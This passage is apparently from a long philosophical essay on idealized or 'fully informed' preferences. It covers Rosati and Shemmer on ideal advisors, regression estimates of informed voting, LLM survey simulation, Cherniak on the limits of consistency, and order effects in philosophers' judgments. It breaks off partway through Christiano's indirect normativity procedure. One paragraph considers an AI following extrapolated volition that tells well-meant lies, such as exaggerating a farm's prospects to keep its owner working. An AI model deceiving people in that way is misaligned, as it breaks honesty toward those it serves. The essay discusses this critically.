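The note concerned a parliament of different people, but we can apply its reasoning to Nora's. Suppose that 99 of the 100 members would give the actual Nora a life worth +1, while one embittered member would give her a life worth −100. If they fail to agree, her life has an expected value of

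0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The 99 would therefore rather accept a life worth nothing to Nora than have no deal, so the embittered member can demand almost everything in return for not hurting her. Another starting point would avoid this, but somebody has to choose it, and we can't work out which to choose from the fact that Nora knows more.

Since the parliament only has to supply evidence about what Nora values, we could run it with several mixtures of members and from several starting points. If nearly all the runs ended in favor of nursing, we would learn something about her, but if the result changed with the mixture, we would learn that the parliament can't settle the matter.

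### An advisor with a different character

Even if one person could know what all these lives are like, the actual Nora might not care what that person thought. Connie Rosati pressed this objection in a 1995 paper. The objection relies on the idea that the ends by which we judge how well someone's life goes must not be completely alien to her own ends. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* identifies this idea as the intuition behind desire-based theories in general.

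In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) illustrates her argument with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this makes them feel, her ideal advisor must be able to empathize with them. If the woman herself has no empathy, she may not care about the advisor's wishes. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate wants her to.

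The argument assumes that what is good for a person must connect with something she could care about. Rosati gave five arguments for a requirement of this kind, and Sarch (2011) argues that none of them succeeds. If Sarch is right, having friends who trust her might be good for the tactless woman even if nothing could make her care about it. But that answer doesn't help the many people who were drawn to the idea of an ideal advisor because they wanted a person's good to depend on her own concerns.

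Rosati herself allowed that the advisor need not be the same person, in the ordinary sense, as the person being advised. According to Shemmer, she thought the advisor's reactions could have authority as long as they addressed the concerns that made us look for a better-informed view. Nora wants to know which life she would find worth living, so she might well listen to someone who had lived both. But Rosati added that becoming fully informed changes a person so much that we can't be sure she hasn't acquired traits we would find repugnant.

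She also complained that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, although the person may have an ideal of herself that conflicts with them. Beaulieu (1997) replied that such ideals are among the person's motives. If Nora wishes she were braver, for example, that wish is one of the attitudes we start from.

Rosati's other main argument is that no such advisor could exist. In her example, as Norlin describes it, one life is full of sympathy for other people and the other is deliberately insensitive to them, so choosing between them also means deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. An ordinary person must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully, whereas trying licorice ice cream doesn't stop anyone from appreciating peach a minute later. An advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to change so completely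 from one to the other that she would have no character of her own from which to prefer either.

Nora's two lives are less opposed than these, since a nurse can love music and a cellist can be kind to the dying. But a cellist spends years learning to find a slightly flat note offensive, while a hospice nurse may learn not to mind how a patient sings. An advisor who fully had both responses would have to decide which one to trust. Norlin thinks Rosati showed that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, but did not show that she is impossible. That seems right, and for lives as close as Nora's the difficulty may be one of degree.

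### Settling for less information

Norlin also suggested a way around both of Rosati's arguments, which are directed at theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory could instead require her to know everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati might accept such a theory, since her own requirement refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", meaning roughly that the person is not upset and knows what information is available. In 1999, while defending a theory that does without hypothetical desires, Mark Murphy similarly suggested that a more modest requirement might escape both Sobel's criticisms and Rosati's.

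"Capable of knowing" is ambiguous, though. Nora could learn what a lifetime of nursing is like by becoming a nurse, or what a lifetime in the orchestra is like by joining it. She couldn't learn both, because each would take her whole working life. If we require her to know everything she could learn separately, we are back to the advisor who has lived both lives. If we require only what she could learn by Friday, she could meet the requirement with some effort, by visiting the hospice, sitting in on a rehearsal and talking to people who have done each job for thirty years.

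Don Loeb, who largely agreed with Sobel, thought that limiting the information created its own problem. In a 1995 paper he considered counting only facts from the science of a person's own day, and objected that a person's good would then depend implausibly on when that person lived. A villager who drank from a contaminated well in 1400 would have been better off boiling the water, although nobody then knew about bacteria. But Loeb also argued that, without a limit, learning everything relevant could take lifetimes, and the person's judgments might keep changing as more information came in.

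Loeb's dilemma is serious for the constitutive reading, because the villager's ignorance can't change whether boiling was good for him. On the evidential reading, his preference was poor evidence, and we now have better evidence. We can also use different amounts of information for different purposes. A historian who asks whether the village was badly off should take the bacteria into account, but someone who asks whether the villager chose sensibly should leave them out.

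### What the informed self could convey

Railton's advisor must turn what she has learned into advice for someone who hasn't learned it. Shemmer asks what standard she should use. If she wants leisure for herself and hard work for the actual person, that doesn't make hard work good for him, since she might be cruel. Stipulating that she is benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means aiming at someone's well-being, which the theory is supposed to define.

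Shemmer considers four versions of Railton's view. On the simplest, the informed self just wants the actual person to have a certain desire. But it would be unreasonable to want him suddenly to acquire a desire unconnected with anything he knows or wants. On the second version, he has all the informed self's information, but then we are asking about the informed self's good, not his. On the third, we ask what the informed self would want him to want once he has heard that she wants him to want it, but this gives no standard for her advice.

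Shemmer therefore adds that it must be rational for the actual person to adopt the desire when he hears of the advice. That person, or at least someone he could reasonably trust, must be able in principle to understand the justification.

A man who is about to drink petrol instead of gin meets this condition easily, because he wants to live and can verify what is in the glass. The condition is harder to meet when a man has only ever tried chocolate ice cream, and his informed self has tried vanilla and prefers it. On Shemmer's view, trying vanilla caused the informed self to prefer it, but that experience gives the man no reason to prefer it unless it shows that vanilla is a means to something he already wants. Even if his informed self says that vanilla would give him a pleasure he has felt before and wants again, nobody can compare the two feelings to confirm this. The informed self's preferences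 may also change with each further moment of life, and its advice will change with them unless something more stable supports it.

The informed self could therefore properly recommend only what the actual person's own goals and publicly available information can support. Shemmer thinks this conflicts with our ordinary idea of what is good for people. He describes going to a good action film because he wanted to see one, having a terrible time and wishing he had seen a drama. Most of us would say the drama would have been better for him, but no information available beforehand could have justified choosing it. Shemmer concludes that we must give up either the theory or some of our intuitions.

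He may be too strict about evidence. Someone who has loved nineteen of the twenty films a friend recommended has good reason to follow the friend's next recommendation, even if neither can compare their feelings directly. An informed self with a similar record could earn the same trust, but nobody has a record of acting on advice from a version of himself who has lived every possible life.

In Nora's case, Shemmer's limit rules out little in the first three grades. Her informed self could justify advice based on the contract, the injured hands or the forty applicants, because Nora could follow the reasoning. If the advice rested only on what forty years of nursing feel like, Shemmer would say that the informed self could not justify it to her.

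### A self the size of a galaxy

Carlsmith thinks it is badly misleading to picture a fully informed Nora as Nora with a very good library, because no human brain could hold so much. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who shows him an ideal world of light bouncing between tiny, intricate, mirror-like machines. The enormous self compares this world, with some hesitation, to happiness and to abstract jazz, but says that it probably isn't conscious and that he can't explain its appeal. Carlsmith could choose a world of happy puppies instead, but his enormous self warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

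By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process. But reading the novel could also make him a convinced egoist, and that doesn't show that he should be one. He also asks what a dog would want if it had full information. We could perhaps build a vast intelligence from a dog, but few people would consult that intelligence about whether to put the dog down. If we should treat human beings differently, we need to explain why.

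The order of learning may matter as well. Two versions of Nora could end up with the same information but want different things, because one met the nurses first and the other met the musicians first. Railton recognized this possibility and made his step-by-step method depend on the order not affecting the result.

At this extreme, the verdict for the mirrors depends on knowledge that no human being has, so an argument idealizes if it goes straight from that verdict to what we should do for Carlsmith. Some verdicts hardly depend on knowledge at all. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. He would presumably still object if he learned a great deal more.

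Yudkowsky was more cautious about positive steps than about warnings, and this matters most for selves this distant. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason we can understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Heeding a warning usually leaves us with more choices, such as eating the cheesecake later.

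If a galaxy-sized Nora told the actual Nora to spend forty years arranging mirrors in a desert, obeying would mean risking her whole life on advice she could neither understand nor check. If it told her not to sell her cello, she could keep it in a cupboard whichever job she took, and would lose almost nothing. But if it warned her against both jobs, obeying would mean giving up everything she had been hoping for, so she would need as good a reason to obey as she would to go to the desert.

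## Estimating informed preferences from data

Surveys record how well-informed people vote, whereas we cannot survey a galaxy-sized Nora. Since the 1990s, political scientists have used these records to estimate how everyone else would vote if they knew as much. This is a reflective procedure that we can carry out now. We start from people's actual votes or opinions, suppose that they know more about politics, and estimate the probability that each of them would then support a given candidate or policy.

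Larry Bartels applied the method to US presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996). Scott Althaus extended it to opinions on policy, and Martin Gilens asked whether it measures the right kind of information.

### How the calculation works

A survey asks people how they voted, notes social characteristics such as age, income, religion and region, and measures how much they know about politics. The analyst then fits an equation of this form:

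P(yᵢ = 1) = F(α + βIᵢ + Σₖ γₖXᵢₖ + Σₖ δₖIᵢXᵢₖ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if person i supports the option and 0 otherwise, Iᵢ is the person's level of information on a scale from 0 to 1, and Xᵢₖ is the person's value on social characteristic k. F is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Bartels used the cumulative normal curve (a probit model), and Althaus used the logistic function, F(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

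The analyst estimates the remaining terms from the survey. The constant α sets the baseline, and β gives the effect of information on someone whose social characteristics are all coded 0. Each γₖ gives the effect of a characteristic among people with no information, and δₖ gives the change in that effect as information rises. The δ terms allow information to push groups in different directions, for example by making union members more likely to support a candidate and business owners less likely.

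The last step is to set information to its maximum for everyone and leave the social characteristics alone:

Pᵢ* = F(α + β + Σₖ (γₖ + δₖ)Xᵢₖ)

Suppose a town of 1,000 voters holds a referendum on charging cars to enter the center. We record one characteristic, with X = 1 for drivers and X = 0 for everyone else, and let I be the share of questions a voter gets right on a quiz about local politics. A logistic model fitted to the survey gives

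z = −1 + 2I + 2X − 4IX.

For a driver who got half the questions right, z = −1 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 0, which gives a 50% chance of supporting the charge. If we raise the driver's score to 1, z = −1 + 2 + 2 − 4 = −1, and the chance falls to 27%. The same change raises a non-driver's chance from 50% to 73%.

| Voters | Number | Quiz score | Support now | Support if fully informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 500 | 0.5 | 50% | 27% |
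| Drivers | 100 | 1 | 27% | 27% |
| Non-drivers | 300 | 0.5 | 50% | 73% |
| Non-drivers | 100 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

At present 500 of the 1,000 voters support the charge, so the vote is tied. If everyone were fully informed, about 454 would support it and it would fail. A voter's probability of supporting the charge changes by more than 18 percentage points on average, but overall support falls by less than 5 points because drivers and non-drivers move in opposite directions.

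### What the studies found

Bartels used national surveys conducted after the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, and measured information by the interviewer's rating of how well informed each person seemed. He tested two reasons for thinking that voters' ignorance does little harm. One is that people who know little may use shortcuts, such as endorsements and party labels, to vote as they would if they knew more. The other is that their mistakes may cancel out across the electorate.

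*Uninformed votes* found evidence against both. The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the fully informed estimate. Many of these differences canceled out, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with a fully informed electorate, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. In a 2008 essay, *The Irrational Electorate*, Bartels wrote that individual voters' choices fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. The popular vote differed from the fully informed estimate by three points on average, which is enough to swing a close election.

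The mistakes don't cancel out because voters don't make them independently. If a million people see the same misleading advertisement, most of those it fools will be wrong in the same direction. However, in later simulations that extended the method to turnout, more knowledge mainly led people to vote who would otherwise have stayed home and strengthened existing leanings. Few people changed sides, and those changes largely averaged out.

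Althaus replaced the interviewer's rating with a quiz on facts such as who holds which office and which party controls Congress. *The case for modelled democracy* (Ahlstrom-Vij 2022) summarizes Althaus's results. Across all the policy questions, simulating an informed public changed the average person's probability of holding an opinion by 12.8 points and the collective result by 6.5 points. The simulated public was less conservative than the real one on the environment and equal rights, but more conservative on moral issues and the proper limits of government. The correction changed the collective preference on nearly half of the governance questions.

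"Fully informed" means much less here than in most reflective procedures. A person can qualify by correctly answering every question on a short quiz. Most voters do not meet this stipulation, but because a few do, researchers can estimate its effect from a survey.

### Resembling one's informed neighbors

The calculation assumes that people who know little would, if they learned more, come to resemble the people in their own social group who already know more. We can write Y(1) for the choice a person would make if fully informed. The method then needs

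P(Y(1) = 1 | X, I < 1) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X, I = 1).

We can observe the right-hand side in the survey, because people with I = 1 have already made their informed choice, but nobody has observed the left-hand side.

Suppose the 100 well-informed drivers learned about local politics at meetings of a drivers' association, which they joined because they already strongly opposed a charge. The other 500 drivers might learn everything on the quiz and remain evenly divided. If so, and if the estimate for non-drivers is right, full information would produce about 569 votes for the charge instead of 454. The charge would pass comfortably, although the survey data are the same.

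Some evidence suggests that this worry is realistic. Adding voters' level of information to the equation makes it fit the votes significantly better, which is one sign that information matters. But adding the number of adults in a voter's household instead, which should have little to do with presidential choice, also improves the fit significantly in three of the five elections from 1992 to 2008. Better fit is therefore weak evidence that information changed anyone's mind. People who follow politics may differ in temperament or values from those who don't.

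One obvious remedy is to add temperament and values to the social characteristics, so that we compare people who are alike in those respects too, but Ahlstrom-Vij explains why this can go too far. Holding all of a person's attitudes fixed rules out in advance that information could change them. He would leave out authoritarianism, for example, although it predicts political opinions very well. People may be born with a tendency toward it, but what they learn early in life can affect whether the tendency develops. He would keep party loyalty and religious affiliation, because without some fixed commitments the model would no longer describe the same person.

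That is a reasonable compromise, but the verdict then depends on which traits we judge to make a voter who she is. If well-informed drivers are less authoritarian for reasons unrelated to what they know, failing to control for authoritarianism attributes an effect of temperament to information. But controlling for it hides a real effect of information if they are less authoritarian because of what they learned. The survey data fit both explanations. The AI that tried to separate Nora's beliefs from her values faced much the same difficulty.

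The method does abstract in one respect, because the town's total doesn't depend on which drivers would change their minds. If 27% of fully informed drivers would support the charge, the result is the same whether or not a particular driver, Ana, is one of them. Mistakes about individuals can cancel within a group, so the total can be right even when the estimate for Ana is badly wrong.

The total of 454 is justified only if the informed drivers' reasons for becoming informed are unrelated to how they vote. This is false in the story about the drivers' association, so the estimate idealizes by O'Neill's test, even though leaving the association out of the equation looks like another case of abstraction.

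Setting everyone's quiz score to 1 is a more visible idealization than the assumption about resemblance, and easier to defend. The score is openly false for 800 voters, and is used to estimate how they would vote if it were true. The assumption about resemblance is meant to be true of the voters as they are, so if it is false, the estimate is wrong even for that hypothetical case.

### Telling people the facts

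We can avoid the assumption by informing people and seeing what they do. If researchers choose at random whom to inform, the informed and uninformed groups will be about the same, on average, in temperament and club membership. This is like a physicist putting friction back into the equations, except that here we make the false assumption true.

In 2001, Gilens combined ordinary survey analysis with randomized experiments of this kind. The facts he gave participants concerned particular policies, such as whether the crime rate was rising and how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. He found that these facts affected people's opinions, and that general quizzes about politics failed to capture the effect. The facts made the most difference to people who already knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they could see what the facts implied. Some other experimenters have found that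 correcting people's factual beliefs changes their opinions less. Gilens also applied the regression method to his experimental groups, which may account for some of the disagreement.

His result creates a problem for Bartels and Althaus. A voter who can name the chief justice and the Speaker of the House counts as fully informed in the equation, even if she doesn't know whether crime is rising. Bartels gave cases in which general knowledge may make matters worse. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said inflation had risen under Reagan, when it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. In 1996, most Republicans said the budget deficit had grown under Clinton, when it had shrunk from $255 billion to $22 billion. He noted that such errors are often most common among people who are otherwise well informed, since they have heard more of what their own party's leaders would like to be true. Assigning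 these people's opinions to everyone may therefore spread their mistakes.

Another approach is the deliberative poll, developed by James Fishkin, in which a representative sample is polled, given good information about an issue, and then polled again. Althaus doubted that this was enough, because he thought being informed includes habits of thought and background knowledge that take much longer than a weekend to acquire. A participant briefed on Saturday may miss a suspicious figure that someone who has followed local politics for twenty years would probably notice.

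*Knowledge and collective preferences* (Sturgis, 2003) compared the regression method with deliberative polling on the same respondents. Both methods indicated that political awareness strongly affects opinion across a range of important policies. This supports the claim that knowledge matters, but two methods can both show this and still give different results for what a particular person would come to think.

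Neither method supplies knowledge of what other people's lives are like, the last of the grades we distinguished for Nora. Critics might say that a quiz on public offices ignores what a hungry person knows about hunger. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that the model holds income and race fixed, so a poor voter keeps whatever she has learned from being poor while gaining the knowledge on the quiz. But the model doesn't give other voters what she has learned, so a rich voter with a perfect score counts as fully informed even if he has never gone hungry.

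### Counting informed votes

Ahlstrom-Vij proposes using these estimates to decide elections. Everyone would vote and take a political quiz, and a statistical model would estimate how they would have voted if fully informed. The modeled votes would determine the winner. He argues only that the idea deserves further study. It is attractive because, unlike some earlier proposals, it addresses public ignorance without taking the vote away from anybody.

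He illustrates it with the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. A 2017 survey asked 2,194 people how they had voted and tested them with six questions about politics. Among these respondents, support for remaining was 49.4%. The model estimated that if everyone had answered all six questions correctly, support would have been 54.5% and Remain would have won.

The estimate may be a good or bad forecast of what informed people would choose, and we can argue about the resemblance assumption. Anyone who uses the estimate to decide the referendum must also answer O'Neill's point about consent. Suppose a man votes to leave and the model gives him a 60% chance of voting to remain if he were informed. The procedure then counts his ballot as more for remaining than for leaving, though he has not agreed to this. Althaus's corrections were largest for people who had not finished high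 school, poor people and people in rural areas, so the procedure would probably alter these voters' ballots most. There may also be few people in these groups with perfect scores. If no perfect scorer in a survey has a certain combination of characteristics, the equation still produces a number by extending patterns from other people.

A less drastic standard takes voters' opinions as given. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk asked only whether people chose the candidate who best matched their stated preferences, and Bartels reports that about 70% did. This standard requires no hypothetical voter, just as we can say that Fred always wanted "the box containing the diamond". But we can't use it to check whether the preferences themselves rest on a mistake.

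In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel considered whether AI should act on the preferences people would have if they were informed and reasoned well about means to their ends. He granted that this would avoid many errors, but he raised two objections. The first is that we never observe such preferences, so we have to apply a corrective filter to the ones we do observe, and the approach is no longer strictly empirical. The filter can change the result, as in the town's referendum, where the same survey gave 454 or 569 votes depending on what we assumed about well-informed drivers.

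Gabriel also objected, following Hume, that someone can be well informed and reason well about means while pursuing any end. A driver might oppose the charge because he enjoys watching bus passengers sit in traffic, and he could still oppose it for that reason after getting a perfect quiz score. Gabriel thought that requiring reason to rule out bad or worthless ends would not give clear guidance, because people disagree too much about what reason requires. He preferred to look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse.

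In a workshop paper, *The alignment problem's problem*, Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) replied that Gabriel had dismissed such preferences too quickly. They sketched a theory in which an enhanced observer's preferences are the target for AI, described an empirical method for approximating those preferences, and argued that the theory and method together answer his objections.

Data can help with Gabriel's first objection. We can test a filter by predicting what people will choose once they know certain facts, then telling them the facts and checking what they choose. It is harder to see how data alone could answer the objection about bad ends. A survey might show that well-informed drivers are less spiteful than others, but not that spite is an error. If we define the observer as someone free of spite, that stipulation answers the objection, and the data only show what such an observer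 would prefer.

### Simulated respondents

Researchers now also use large language models to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, for instance by age, region and party, and ask how that person would answer. In principle, they could add that the person has learned certain facts, and so estimate the person's informed preference without finding anyone similar.

Results for ordinary respondents have been mixed. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models predicted people's choices about energy better than random guessing, but not well enough for practical use. *Llms, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) found that random forests, an older statistical method trained on real survey answers, were slightly more accurate than language models, whose accuracy also varied across demographic groups. Both studies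 date from early 2025, and current models are much more capable in general.

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that a simulation can also improve at predicting individuals while getting worse at describing the public. Suppose 60% of a group support a policy. A model that answers "support" for every member is right 60% of the time, but it describes a unanimous group. A model that answers "support" at random for 60% of them describes the group correctly, but is right about individuals only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). We want the second model for a referendum, but the first is better for advising Ana.

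*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) comes closer to a reflective procedure. It prompts a language model to say which position someone with a given demographic profile would take after weighing a list of claims and counterpoints. The stipulated information is much clearer than with a quiz score, because we can read exactly what the simulated person has heard.

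Checking the answer is harder because surveys record what people think with the information they have. This is true of the General Social Survey, one of the sources for *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026). Suppose we simulate a driver who has just learned that the charge would pay for a bus to his street, and the simulation correctly predicts that he would now support the charge. If the real driver opposed it when he answered the survey because he hadn't heard about the bus, we would mark the correct prediction as a mistake, and a model could score better by ignoring the information we gave it.

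A fairer test would use a randomized experiment. We could tell 200 randomly chosen voters about the bus, use the model to predict how their answers would differ from those of 200 others, and only then look at the results. If its predictions were accurate in many such experiments, we would have some reason to trust it about the next fact of the same kind. We would have much less reason to trust it about a voter who had learned all the information an AI has, because no experiment includes a group of such voters.

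## Thinking faster, longer and without error

Omar owns a dairy farm with his brother. A developer has offered to buy it and wants an answer by five o'clock today. Omar is leaning toward selling, but he suspects he would decide differently if he could think better than he can this afternoon. "Think better" could mean any of four stipulations.

| Stipulation | What it gives Omar | Whether we can make it true |
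|---|---|---|
| The same thinking, sooner | By five o'clock, he reaches the conclusion he would otherwise reach next Tuesday. | Yes, if the developer will wait until Tuesday |
| More time at the same ability | He has a year, with his usual memory and habits of thought. | Yes, though he will be a year older and the offer may have gone |
| Greater memory or intelligence | He can keep thirty years of accounts in his head and see how prices, debts and weather affect one another. | Partly, with a spreadsheet or an accountant |
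| Freedom from error | His beliefs never conflict, and it makes no difference which argument he hears first. | No |

Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" covers everything in the table except freedom from error, which other theories add. Rawls, for example, assumed that the person choosing a plan of life makes no mistakes in reasoning.

Thinking faster would not by itself change Omar's verdict, so the argument abstracts from how fast he thinks. The verdict does depend on the assumption that he has finished thinking. That assumption is false at five o'clock, but we can make it true by asking the developer to wait.

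Speeding up someone's thinking is less simple when it involves other people. At a thousand times his usual speed, Omar would get through a year's thinking in under nine hours. But if his wife took ten seconds to answer a question, the wait would feel to him like nearly three hours. Either he would have to think without her, or we would have to speed her up too.

### Where extra time becomes extra ability

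Yudkowsky admitted that it was arbitrary to extend "thought faster" from an extra week on the banana problem to thinking smarter. He had in mind "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes", such as running them on more neurons or computing power.

The extension is harmless for a chess program that examines positions in a fixed order. It chooses the same move after ten minutes on a slow computer as after one minute on a computer ten times as fast, so giving it more computing power has the same effect as giving it more time. Adding neurons to Omar's brain is different, because somebody would have to decide where they go and what they connect to, and different decisions might produce people who want different things.

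Assuming extra time can also mean assuming extra ability. With enough paper and patience, Omar could carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can perform, including a simulation of somebody much cleverer than he is. He might copy symbols for thousands of years and read off the word "sell" at the end without understanding any of the reasons. He must be able to follow the reasoning himself if we are to leave out only time pressure. For instance, comparing twenty considerations in pairs takes 190 comparisons. He can't hold them all in his head, but he can write them down over a weekend and understand each one. If the verdict instead depends on a pattern he couldn't grasp however long he looked at the paper, we have given him an ability he lacks.

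Philosophers have long assumed that people have better memories than they do. Christopher Cherniak (1983) called this idealization "virtually universal in philosophy" and gave W. V. Quine's influential model of human belief as an example. Cherniak argued that the structure of human memory matters to basic philosophical questions, not just to teachers and engineers. It may also affect what Omar wants. He and his brother get on well partly because Omar has forgotten most of what his brother said after their father's funeral. If we give Omar perfect recall, he may want to sell the farm just to be rid of his brother.

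### The cost of perfect consistency

To be free of error, Omar would at least need beliefs that don't contradict one another. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, calculated how much computation it would take to check this with a truth table, which lists every way of assigning true or false to a set of propositions. Suppose Omar believes that the farm will lose money if milk prices fall, that prices will fall, and that the farm won't lose money. These beliefs involve two propositions, so the table has four lines. No line makes all three beliefs true, so they are inconsistent.

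With n logically independent propositions, the table has 2ⁿ lines. Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe:

- Lines checked per second: about 2.9 × 10²³
- Seconds available: 2 × 10¹⁰ × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁷
- Lines checked in all: about 1.8 × 10⁴¹
- Lines in the table for 138 propositions: 2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹

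The computer would still have almost half the table left. If the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, as currently estimated, the computer would already fail at 137 propositions. The limit changes little because each additional proposition doubles the size of the table. By Cherniak's rough estimate, an adult's mind holds about 100,000 items of general knowledge and two million memories of particular events.

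There are quicker methods than truth tables. If the 138 propositions fall into 23 unconnected groups of six, we can check each group separately, which takes only 23 × 2⁶ = 1,472 lines. Computer programs use various shortcuts and can often handle thousands of propositions. But nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Whether one exists is the P versus NP problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as open. Omar also can't tell in advance which of his beliefs are unconnected. He may think his views on family loyalty have nothing to do with his accounts until he has to decide whether to buy out his brother.

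Beliefs that use "all" and "some" are harder still. Cherniak pointed out that no algorithm, however long it runs, can tell for every argument in standard logic whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Alonzo Church had proved this half a century earlier, but philosophers often suppose that a rational agent can always tell.

A person could still be consistent by luck, but we have no reason to think anyone is that lucky, and nobody could check millions of varied beliefs in this way. An argument that requires Omar to be fully consistent therefore idealizes him, as it would anyone else. He could meet a weaker requirement, that the beliefs relevant to his decision be consistent. If they involve only twelve propositions, the truth table has 4,096 lines, and a laptop could find a contradiction almost at once, though Omar would still have to choose which belief to give up.

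### Whether reflection removes error

More reflection might at least make Omar less sensitive to things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which he hears the arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) that the order of a set of moral puzzles affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they tried to eliminate the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects.

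Each participant judged two cases in random order. In Switch, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it kills one. The other case was either Push, in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The effect size, Cohen's d, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

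| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, people rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good when they considered it first and mildly bad when they had just considered something worse. Philosophers were no less susceptible to this order effect than other academics, although the study was large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference. Among 99 professors who specialized in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

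The researchers told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce the order effect, but it changed people's judgments. Of those told to reflect, 39% gave both cases the same rating, compared with 54% of the others.

Wording had an even larger effect. In one puzzle, a disease threatens 800 people. One program will save 200 of them, and another has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Across this puzzle and a similar one about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by how many people would "be saved", and 79% did when they were described by how many would "die". The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

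One could defend these answers as rational. David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second puzzle each person saw, but it did not. They also expected experts to know that the numbers were meant to be exact.

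Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, reports that later studies have confirmed the effect of order on philosophers. But the 2015 experiment tested very little reflection. The median time on the first boxcar case rose from 49 seconds to 98, whereas Yudkowsky gave his banana-seeker a week. The results surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who said they were still inclined to think that people with enough expertise would not be swayed much. Their study is good reason to doubt that a brief request to think carefully removes these errors, but it is little evidence of what a year of reflection would do.

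Greater ability may not remove them either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did unusually well on short mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers. They also cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the wording of the disease puzzle than college students were.

Long reflection could even make order effects worse, because people build on their earlier conclusions. In the 2012 experiment, 62% or 46% of philosophers went on to endorse a general principle about harming people, depending on which cases they had seen first. If a person then applied the principle to a hundred other questions, the arbitrary order of the cases would affect every answer. However, the evidence that order affects which principles people endorse is weak, since the corresponding figures in 2015 were 59% and 62%.

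We might stipulate that the order of the arguments makes no difference to Omar, but then we have to say what he would conclude. Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 orders. An AI could predict his verdict for several thousand of them. If he kept the farm in nearly all of these, we could ignore the order. If he kept it in half and sold it in the rest, his verdict would have a lot of what Yudkowsky called spread, and removing the influence of order would not tell us which half was right.

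### Errors we can check

Other errors are easier to identify because events expose them. As *Position* pointed out in 2026, extrapolation presupposes accuracy and competence, because without some standard for knowing and thinking well, we can't work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The paper recommends testing AI systems by comparing their forecasts with what happens, and their medical recommendations with patients' later health.

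This argument is strongest when we apply it to the AI that does the extrapolating. If the AI has false beliefs about milk prices, it can't tell what Omar would want if he knew the truth about them. We can test the AI's forecasts of milk prices, so its accuracy doesn't have to be an idealization. But an accurate AI may still have to predict someone who makes mistakes. It could correctly predict that Omar would sell after a year's thought, even if he would sell because of a mistake he made in the second month.

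The paper says that its standards provide "an objectivity of means, not of ends". An outcome can show whether a plan for the farm made money, but not whether making money was worth the quarrel with Omar's brother. No outcome shows whether diverting the boxcar deserves a 3.2 or a 4.2. Outside checks can therefore help define "without error" for errors about facts or means, but they help much less when people disagree about what matters.

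*Position* also distinguishes honesty from accuracy and competence. According to the paper, extrapolation would probably favor honesty but does not guarantee it. Many people overestimate their abilities and prospects, and the paper notes that these illusions help keep them motivated. If extrapolated humanity approved of some well-meant lies, an AI that followed CEV would tell them. It might exaggerate the farm's prospects to keep Omar working. The paper would forbid such lies even if extrapolated humanity approved of them.

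### One person and an unlimited computer

We could also leave the agent's abilities alone and improve the conditions in which he thinks. *A formalization of indirect normativity*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012), describes such a procedure exactly. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what to value, instead of a list of values. The essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives one reason to want this, which is that human values change in response to new evidence and ideas, so we don't want an AI to learn a fixed set.

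Christiano's procedure has four steps:

1. We collect detailed brain scans of one person and define H as a mathematical model of the brain that explains them.
2. We define T as an idealized computer with no limit on its memory or running time.
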